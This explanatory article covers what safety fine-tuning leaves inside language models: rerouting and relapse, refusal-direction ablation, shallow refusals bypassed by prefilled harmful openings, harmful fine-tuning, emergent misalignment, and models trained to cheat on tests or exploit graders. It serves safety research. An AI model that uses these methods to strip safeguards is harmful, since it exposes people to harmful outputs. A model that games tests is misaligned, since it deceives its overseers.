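# Rerouting of unwanted behaviour after targeted safety fine-tuning

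## What safety fine-tuning does and what counts as another route

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model so that it refuses certain requests or avoids certain behaviour. It often works on the cases it targets, but its effect on the behaviour elsewhere is harder to determine. A model that no longer explains how to make a poison when a user asks outright may still explain it when the user asks for a scene in a novel. It may also start explaining it again after a company trains it further on customer-service transcripts. People use "rerouting" loosely for all such cases, although the causes differ and the remedies probably do too. Telling the cases apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and how training changes the model.

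### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, writes as

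P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A refusal, in these terms, is a run of tokens that training has made likely after a certain kind of request.

The probabilities come from a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units ("neurons"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a weight is the strength of one such connection. Training sets the weights, and once it stops they stay the same for every user and every prompt. Activations are the numbers that the units compute from a particular input, so they change with every new token. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer reads a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds to it. Because these contributions add up, several parts of the network can raise the probability of the same word at once.

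Developers first pre-train the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might carry on with more questions about capitals.

### Three ways to change what it does

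Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For safety, the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is the same as in pre-training, except that it usually covers only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to produce the refusal and not the request. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is also much smaller. For OLMo 2, an open model, it peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Each adjustment changes the model's prediction of the next token after a particular stretch of text, so SFT most directly affects answers to prompts that resemble its examples.

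Preference training works from comparisons. Someone sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to train on such pairs directly, without first building a separate model to score answers. Write c for the chosen answer, r for the rejected one, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss for one pair is

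loss = −log σ( β log[π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β log[π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)] )

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger β ties the model more closely to the frozen copy. Each ratio measures how far an answer's probability has moved since the start. At the first step nothing has moved, both terms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Now suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times likelier and the harmful answer ten times less likely. The loss falls to about 0.49. The push on that pair weakens as well, since DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model still ranks it.

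The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the refusal and the harmful answer. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so lowering the harmful answer's probability raises the probability of other answers, but the loss doesn't require the refusal to be one of them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without example answers. The model generates its own, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. In Lambert's notation, the change to the weights is proportional to

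Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of the sampled output a after the text s, and Ψ is a score for how good that output was. If Ψ is negative, the update makes the output less probable. The score may come from a model of human preferences or, in a subject such as mathematics, from an automatic check. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though Lambert notes that work on reasoning models often leaves this out.

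RL can only score what the model produces during training. If a bad behaviour appears in 2% of answers and the trainer samples four answers per prompt, about 92% of prompts will produce no examples of it.

Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with SFT, then RL, then SFT again on roughly 800,000 samples, then a final round of RL. In a sequence like that, later stages keep changing the weights that an earlier safety stage set.

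SFT, DPO and RL all act on the model's outputs. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the people who design the training specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. An example refusal shows what the answer should look like, but not which connections should change. Training might remove the computation behind a harmful answer, or it might leave that computation intact and add something that outweighs it. Nobody could tell which had happened from the model's answers to the training prompts alone.

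### Naming a route from outside and from inside

A route is a way a model produces a behaviour. Testers can specify a route by the inputs that trigger the behaviour or by the internal computation that produces it.

Naming the behaviour by inputs requires deciding which prompts to use and what counts as an instance of it, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) sets out. The rate is the share of answers to those prompts that show the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) also measure the rate on matched prompts without the trigger. They trained one model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and the matched cases differ only in that detail. If the rate is high with the trigger and low without it, the trigger matters. If the rate is high either way, the model gives that answer regardless of the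 trigger, and there is no separate route.

Triggers can be narrow or very broad. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built one model that cheats on multiple-choice questions only when the prompt contains a planted hint, and another that gives harmful replies to many kinds of open-ended questions. A single model can have both kinds of trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) distinguishes misbehaviour that standard tests reveal from conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

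Naming a route by its computation takes more work. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations (often a single direction) that correspond to a concept, and for circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them. A pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers have to strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Even then, the pattern may be one of several that produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only structure behind its refusals.

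Routes identified by input don't always match routes identified by computation. A request inside a story and a request in Welsh may set off the same circuit, which makes them two routes by input but one by computation. The reverse is also possible, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports broadly similar misbehaviour that runs along quite different internal directions, depending on the training data. Anyone claiming rerouting therefore has to specify which kind of route they mean, because finding a new trigger doesn't show that the computation is new.

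### Models with a known fault

Routes are hard to study in a commercial model because nobody knows in advance which faults it has. Researchers often work instead with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. *Model organisms of misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, argues for building them but acknowledges that one produced with heavy artificial steering shows only that a behaviour is possible. If a fault arises in a realistic setting while the developers are trying to avoid it, the result gives some evidence about how likely that fault is.

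Training that plants a behaviour in a model organism can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues compared two model organisms that each showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, but the other repeated itself. A method that suppresses the behaviour in the damaged model might not work in a functioning product.

Researchers often choose to study emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Nobody had trained it on those answers,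 so this fault has no single obvious trigger for a safety trainer to target.

### Residual route, relapse or rerouting

For example, a model might sometimes explain how to make a poison. Route A is the plain request, and route B is the same request inside a short story. Before safety training, the model complies with 30% of the plain requests and 2% of the story requests. After training, it complies with none of the plain requests.

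If route B is still at 2% after the training, a user who gets the instructions through a story is using a residual route, meaning one that existed before the training and that the training did not close. If route B has risen to 10% because the training suppressed route A, this is rerouting in the strict sense.

In a relapse, the developer later trains the model on something else, perhaps unrelated to poisons, and compliance with plain requests rises from 0% back to, say, 12%. Compliance through route B need not change.

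Distinguishing a residual route from rerouting takes more than one measurement. In the table below, the control is a copy of the same starting model that receives the same amount of training, but on neutral examples instead of examples that suppress route A.

| Route A, before and after | Route B, before and after | Route B in the control, after | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 0% | 2% → 2% | 2% | Residual route |
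| 30% → 0% | 2% → 10% | 2% | Rerouting |
| 30% → 0% | 2% → 10% | 10% | Route B rose for some other reason |
| 30% → 0% | 10% → 10% | 2% | Route B did not rise, but without the suppression it would have shrunk |

Suppression can explain a rise in route B only if route A fell. If nobody measured route B before the fine-tuning, a tester who finds it at 10% afterwards can't tell whether it rose or was already that high. The control matters because any fine-tuning may shift a model's behaviour somewhat. If route B rose from 2% to 10% but the control ended at 6%, only four of the eight points of increase would be due to the suppression.

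Controls like this are common. Betley and colleagues trained comparison models in much the same way on secure code and did not see similar misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies models that learn to cheat on programming tests, and its control models trained in a copy of the same environment with the loopholes patched. That study also ran each condition four or five times, because two runs of the same training can produce different results.

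Measuring a low rate of harmful answers takes many prompts. If a model gives 2 harmful answers to 100 prompts, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Even if it gives none, the true rate could still be around 3%.

When internal routes share the same prompts, removing one can raise the measured rate of another without making it stronger. Suppose computation A produces the bad answer in 30% of cases and computation B in 2%, and B can produce it only in the 70% of cases where A did not act. Within those cases, B's rate is 2/70, or about 2.9%. If A is removed, B is unchanged, and B is equally likely in the cases A used to account for, then B will produce the bad answer in about 2.9% of all cases. Suppression caused that rise, so strictly it counts as rerouting. A jump to 10% would need some other explanation. The problem doesn't arise when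 story prompts and plain prompts are in separate test sets.

### What does the adapting

Chatting with a finished model changes its activations but not its weights. With a residual route, then, users do the adapting, by searching for inputs that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Once plain requests fail, more people may try stories, which would increase the number of harmful answers through route B even though its rate per prompt is still 2%. In a usage log, this could look like rerouting within the model, but testing the old and new versions on a fixed set of prompts would show that the rate had not changed.

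In a relapse, the weights change because somebody trains the model again. This could be the original developer adding a stage for mathematics, or an outside company fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, for its own purposes. Durability is how well a suppression survives such training. He and colleagues test it by training further on the data that caused the fault and, separately, on unrelated reasoning problems. A developer who trains on unrelated problems may not intend to bring the fault back. The original developer of an open-weight model also has little recourse, because it cannot recall the weights after release.

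Strict rerouting requires the weights to adapt to the suppression itself, under training that makes route A less likely while leaving route B unpenalised or even rewarding it. RL on a task that rewards cheating is the obvious candidate. For example, a grader might detect one way of faking a passed test but miss another. Each time the model samples the undetected cheat, the answer gets a high score and the update makes that cheat more likely. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, but the undetected cheat must appear at least occasionally among the sampled answers, because RL cannot directly reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

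## What remains inside the model after a behaviour is suppressed

Researchers have compared models' internals before and after fine-tuning to find out whether safety training removes the computation behind a harmful answer or only outweighs it. They have mostly found that the computation remains, so the behaviour could return, but showing that anything will bring it back requires separate evidence.

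### How a layer writes to the residual stream

A transformer keeps one residual stream for each token. In GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the stream is a list of 1,024 numbers, and each of the 24 layers adds to it in two steps. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens. A block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then takes the updated stream x and adds

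MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

Each term comes from one neuron. The neuron's key vector k and value vector v are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt. The product x · k is large when the stream points in roughly the same direction as k, and the function g turns that product into the neuron's activation, m. So k determines when the neuron activates, and v determines what it adds to the stream. Some value vectors make particular words more likely because they point in a similar direction to the model's vectors for those words.

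If one neuron promotes a swear word, training could make the word rarer by changing that neuron's value vector. It could also leave the neuron unchanged and either shift the residual stream so that the neuron rarely activates or change other neurons so that they cancel its contribution.

### Toxicity in GPT-2 before and after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the neurons in GPT-2 medium that promote insults and swearing. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels text toxic or not from the residual stream in the last layer. They used a set of 561,808 online comments, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. The probe is a direction in the same 1,024-dimensional space as the model's value vectors, so they could compare it with each of them using cosine similarity, which is 1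 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Researchers kept the 128 value vectors closest to the probe and checked which words each one promoted. One vector in layer 19 mostly promoted swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". Subtracting it from the residual stream while the model continued 1,199 provocative prompts lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

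Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The activations of the toxic vectors dropped because the residual stream no longer pointed as strongly towards the keys that switch them on.

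Tiny changes can do this because each layer's input, the residual stream, is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. If 50,000 neurons each add one ten-thousandth of a unit in the same direction, the stream moves by five units. In GPT-2 most neurons are nearly off at any moment, and g gives a slightly negative number for them. DPO had nudged many value vectors in one direction, and the negative activations made them push the stream in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues suspected that the change was spread so thinly because DPO ties the model to a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages any large move.

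The toxic vectors still worked after DPO. Multiplying the key vectors of the seven neurons closest to the probe by ten made those neurons switch on much more easily. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, while the model's fluency stayed the same.

### Where later work corrected this account

Quieting a model's most toxic neurons reproduces less than a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity, according to tests on four models by Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024). *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* tested the claim that DPO works mainly by quieting a few such neurons. They took each model as it was before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

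The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them shifted in ways that pushed the residual stream away from toxicity, some by contributing less in the toxic direction and others by contributing more in the opposite one. The remaining neurons shifted towards toxicity and cancelled part of this effect. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the helpful shifts, the toxicity score fell further than under DPO in Mistral (0.138, compared with 0.191) and nearly as far in Llama (0.278, compared with 0.241).

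This corrects the explanation of how DPO lowers toxicity, but not the finding that the toxic vectors survive. The value vectors from before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in all four models. With this correction, the seven-neuron experiment still shows that turning those neurons up is enough to produce toxic text, but it doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by turning them down.

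### Wrappers around an intact ability

Earlier experiments had also found that old abilities survived plain fine-tuning, though the change it added looked different. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used tiny transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, nearly always a's, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a's and adding one.

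With a low learning rate, the model seems to have kept its ability to count a's. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, it went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's intermediate activity. The researchers called the added part a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an otherwise unchanged ability.

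In an experiment closer to safety training, they then pre-trained small language models on simple children's stories, some of which contained a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They compared these with a model that had seen no twists in pre-training. Under one of the fine-tuning methods, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories, according to an automatic classifier. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the rate had risen to 56% for the suppressed model and 31% for the comparison model. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 44%. The suppressed model had evidently kept something that helped it relearn to write twists.

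Jain and colleagues found conditions under which fine-tuning changed the underlying ability. They used learning rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the pre-training rate, and at the higher one the probe sometimes recovered the old count less well. The claim that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper therefore applies to fine-tuning at low learning rates. The wrappers were concentrated in a few neurons, whereas DPO's changes were spread across the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO's constraint to stay close to the starting model might explain this difference, but none of these studies tested that.

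### One direction for refusal, or several

Refusal is something that safety training strengthens, so here researchers could try removing the safeguard and see what was underneath. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each one they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave one candidate direction per layer and token position, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal. With r as that direction, scaled to length one, they erased it from the stream at every layer:

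x′ = x − (r · x) r

After the direction was removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

The same erasure can be made permanent by editing the weights, which costs under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised the share that Qwen 7B answered from 7% to 79%. The edited Llama 2 7B answered 23% of the requests with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and 80% without it. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. The edit uses no examples of harmful answers, so whatever the edited models wrote must have come from abilities they already had.

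Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said that the direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that can each control refusal. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

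In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the activation directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from declining to help with a crime to pointing out that a question is incomplete. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and the refusals differed mostly in style.

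Erasing the directions distinguished the kinds of refusal more clearly. In Gemma 2, erasing the direction for any single kind reversed at most 14% of refusals on a mixed test set, but erasing one direction averaged over all 11 kinds reversed 81%. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoder features, which are the many directions a helper network produces when it splits up a model's activity. They found that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while a larger set is specific to particular topics or styles.

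Model components and weights also show redundancy. In the four models of *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), 28% to 48% of the relevant components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of steering all of them. In one of those models, Qwen3-4B, the remaining components alone could still produce about 35% of the effect. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for selecting the 1% of weights most relevant to refusal. The two selections overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet either was enough to install refusal.

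On this evidence, a single direction can control refusal even though several partly separate computations feed into it. Some of these computations may act as backups. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. That would count as rerouting without any change to the weights, though it preserves refusal rather than a harmful behaviour. Whether harmful behaviours have similar backups is a separate question, and it matters for any method that penalises chosen internal features.

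### Does the training method change what is inside?

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse, using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that resembles DPO but has no frozen copy of the starting model.

In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. The components involved also differed by training method. In Llama, ordinary SFT left one attention head with a strong effect against refusal (−0.33). SFT with reasoning reduced that effect to −0.20, and a late-layer MLP block became dominant. With ORPO, the head's effect was only −0.15, and the main contribution was spread across several MLP blocks. Gemma and Qwen showed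 other patterns, so the starting model also matters.

The models differed in their behaviour as well as their internals. On a set of harmful requests, many of them disguised, Llama gave harmful answers 34% of the time after ordinary SFT, 7% after SFT with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. But ORPO trained on a different selection of prompts from the other two, which may explain some of its advantage. Nguyen and colleagues tested only models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. In a repeat run of one model, 7% of the harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

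Findings about what DPO leaves behind in GPT-2 therefore may not apply to models trained another way. They are even weaker evidence about current commercial models, which are much larger and go through many stages of training.

### From an intact mechanism to a returning behaviour

Finding that a mechanism is still in the model does not establish that the behaviour will return. The first difficulty is working out how much of the mechanism remains. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into the presence of information inside a network, and a toy experiment shows why. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reporting one feature. They measured how well the output still separated inputs with that feature from inputs without it, on a scale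 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

After suppression, the score was 0.504. When training had left the compressing half of the network fixed, restoring a single number in the output layer raised the score to 0.820. When training could also change the compressing half, the same repair gave 0.501. In that second case, a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature, although more flexible probes still detected some. The feature appeared suppressed in the network's outputs in both cases. Samanta and colleagues also found that training only the other outputs could weaken the suppressed feature, so further training may weaken a hidden ability as well as revive it. However, these networks are far simpler than a language model.

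Even where the mechanism clearly works, something has to trigger it. In the experiments on language models, the researchers triggered it deliberately, with full access to the weights. Lee and colleagues multiplied key vectors by ten, a change that ordinary use cannot make and that further training would be unlikely to make by accident. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction and erased it. Jain and colleagues warned that a company might remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on something superficially unrelated, but in their own experiments they revived abilities by training on tasks that used them.

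Yang and colleagues likewise suggested that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring toxicity back, because DPO masks it so thinly. They didn't test this, and their results could be evidence against it. If the protection is spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons, losing the contribution of any few hundred should usually make little difference. To bring toxicity back, a disturbance would have to push many neurons in the same direction. Further training on toxic text would presumably do this, but random damage probably wouldn't.

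A behaviour also doesn't need an intact mechanism to appear. In the story experiment, the model that had never seen a twist in pre-training wrote twists in 81% of its stories after 3,000 steps, compared with 75% for the model that had learned twists and then had them suppressed. The surviving ability gave the second model a large head start over the first few hundred steps, but it no longer mattered after that.

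## Refusals that depend on the first few words

An ability that survives safety training still needs a trigger, and in some chat models the first words of the answer are enough. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had mostly changed how models begin an answer to a harmful request, and had changed much less about how they continue once a harmful answer is under way. The resulting refusals are shallow, because they depend mostly on training changes to the first few words.

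### Where the trained model differs from the base model

Qi and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained chat versions on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To locate the changes, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each instruction. They fed these answers to the base and chat versions, and at every position they compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

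D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two agree exactly, D is zero. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the base model gives them 10% and 90% while the chat model gives them 99% and 1%. Then D is about 2.2. If the base model gives 88% and 12% and the chat model 90% and 10%, D is only 0.002.

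In both pairs of models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Some of that decline may have little to do with safety, since Qi and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in alignment training generally.

In another test, the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for the base models and let them continue. Without this opening, the base versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the answer already began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The chat versions had rates of 0% and 2.1% without a prewritten opening. Shorter openings worked less well, and "I apologize" alone left both base models at about 14%. Evidently pre-training had already taught these models how to finish a refusal, so safety training could prevent most harmful answers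 by teaching them to start one.

A model can become much safer like this while the rest of a harmful answer stays about as likely as before, because the probability of an answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest | harmful opening)

Suppose that before training, the probability that an answer starts badly is 0.5 and the probability that it then continues badly is 0.9, which gives a product of 0.45. If training cuts only the first probability, to 0.001, the product drops to 0.0009. The model now looks very safe in ordinary tests, but when an answer does start badly, it still continues badly nine times in ten. The chat version of Llama behaved somewhat like this. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content for 42.1% of the instructions, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so for 57.0%.

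### Why training stops at the opening

The training data partly explains why refusals depend on the first few words. Example refusals written for SFT don't begin with half a bomb recipe and then change course, so the model gets no practice at recovering from a bad opening. In RL, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a bad opening for the grader to penalise.

In SFT, the gradient from a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident of that token. It is large at the start of an answer if the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.1, but almost zero after "I cannot fulfill your" if the model already gives the next word 0.99. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem for SFT and DPO. The theorem assumes that beyond some position the base model gives every correct next token a probability above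 1 − ε. A weight change can then alter the probabilities at those positions by at most a constant times √(2ε).

Real models only loosely fit that assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models and found that the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but described values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. When ε is 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees a small value. The theorem gives a plausible reason for the pattern but doesn't predict how strong it will be in a real model.

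Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument about training on a score for harm. Once the earlier tokens have settled whether an answer is harmful, nothing later can change the score, so the later positions get no training signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens also feed into every later prediction, and so receive training signal from many terms of the loss. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model favours small changes, such as a new opening. These explanations are compatible, and nobody seems to have worked out how much each contributes. They all suggest that just adding more ordinary refusals to the training data won't extend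 the change much further into the response.

### A residual route

Shallow refusal looks like a residual route. The base model could already continue a harmful answer, and safety training changed the opening but left much of that ability in place. The input that defines the route here includes the part of the answer already written. Shallow refusal would be rerouting only if training on the opening had made the harmful continuation more likely than before.

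KL divergence can't settle this because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a signed measure, the log probability of each token of a harmful answer before safety training minus its log probability afterwards. At positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. If these are natural logarithms, 3.3 means that a typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely, which is the opposite of what rerouting would produce. Even baseline training had an effect well into the answer, which suggests that "the first few tokens" is too strict as a general description.

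### Practising recovery from a bad start

If the training data never contain a recovery, the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer:

loss = −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful.

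After this training, the model gave harmful answers 2.8% of the time when its answer started with five tokens of a harmful opening, down from 42.1%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to attacks that the training hadn't imitated, though the improvement varied more between attacks. With adversarial text found by automated search, the rate on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model lost little usefulness, and its win rate in a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

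The protection seems to be strongest where the training examples put the harmful text. Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model in three ways, then tested each version with 25 tokens of harmful text placed either at the start of an answer or partway through a refusal. After ordinary refusal training, the model gave harmful answers about 76% of the time in both tests. Training on recoveries from a harmful start reduced this to 3.8% when the text came at the start, but only to 18.4% when it came partway through. Training instead on recoveries at random points, choosing the hardest of 32 for each example, gave rates of 6.5% and 2.7%.

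So recovery training carries over only partly to new positions. Longer stretches of harmful text also made it less effective. With 100 tokens of harmful text at the start of the answer, both kinds of recovery training left the model at about 21%. These experiments all used supervised examples, but PEARL extends recovery training to reinforcement learning.

### Protecting the opening during later training

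Shallow refusals should also be easy to undo, since further training has to change only a few words. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The probabilities of the first tokens moved the most. They therefore tried holding those tokens in place, using a loss that multiplies the ordinary SFT update for each token by

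w = 2σ( β [log π₀ − log π] )

Here π₀ is the probability that the original chat model gives the token, π is the current probability, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. At the start, π equals π₀ and w is 1, so the update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If training then makes a token ten times as likely, w drops to about 0.02 when β is 2, and the token's probability nearly stops changing. When β is 0.1, w is still about 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

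With these settings, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples left the harmful rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn harmless tasks, reaching 37.4% accuracy on school mathematics, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the strong setting to every token lowered the harmful rate to 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy fell to 2.1%. Applying the weak setting to every token gave almost no protection, with a harmful rate of 86.2%. This is good evidence that the opening matters, because protecting the first five tokens was enough to block most of the damage.

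However, the constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, to keep early steps from breaking the refusals before the constraint took effect. Without this warm-up, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the harmful rate to 29.1% despite the constraint. For one harmless task, summarising chat messages, the warm-up seems to account for nearly all of the protection. Ordinary fine-tuning on this task raised the harmful rate to 23.4%, compared with 23.1% with only the constraint and 3.8% with only the warm-up.

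The constraint also works only if whoever runs the training applies it. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through a paid service could do so, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### Fixed refusals and answers that fit the request

The wording of a refusal, as well as its position in the answer, may affect how long it lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock refusals are brittle because they have so little to do with the request. The chat version of Llama 3 8B began half of its answers to 1,000 harmful prompts with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary prompts, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers.

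Researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed but unrelated sentence. The model learned both responses almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and also gave them to new harmful prompts. When it was trained on answers written for each prompt, it never reached the same score. That comparison is less informative, because the score measured overlap with the exact wording, and only a fixed sentence can be memorised whole.

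The training signal is more informative. On the same four harmful prompts, the gradient (how strongly training pushes to change the model's output weights) was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for answers written for the prompts. Those answers were much closer to what the model would have written anyway, so training had to change it far less.

Zhang and colleagues then built a method called NEST on this idea. They weaken a chat model's tendency to give stock refusals, then prompt it to analyse why a request is harmful before responding. Its answers become the training examples for a base model. In the main experiment, they trained each base model on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, and then on another 10,000 harmless ones with no safety examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after that second round.

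| Answers used in safety training | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| Fixed refusals, "deep" | 64.8% → 76.4% | 15.7% → 85.2% | 77.4% → 82.0% |
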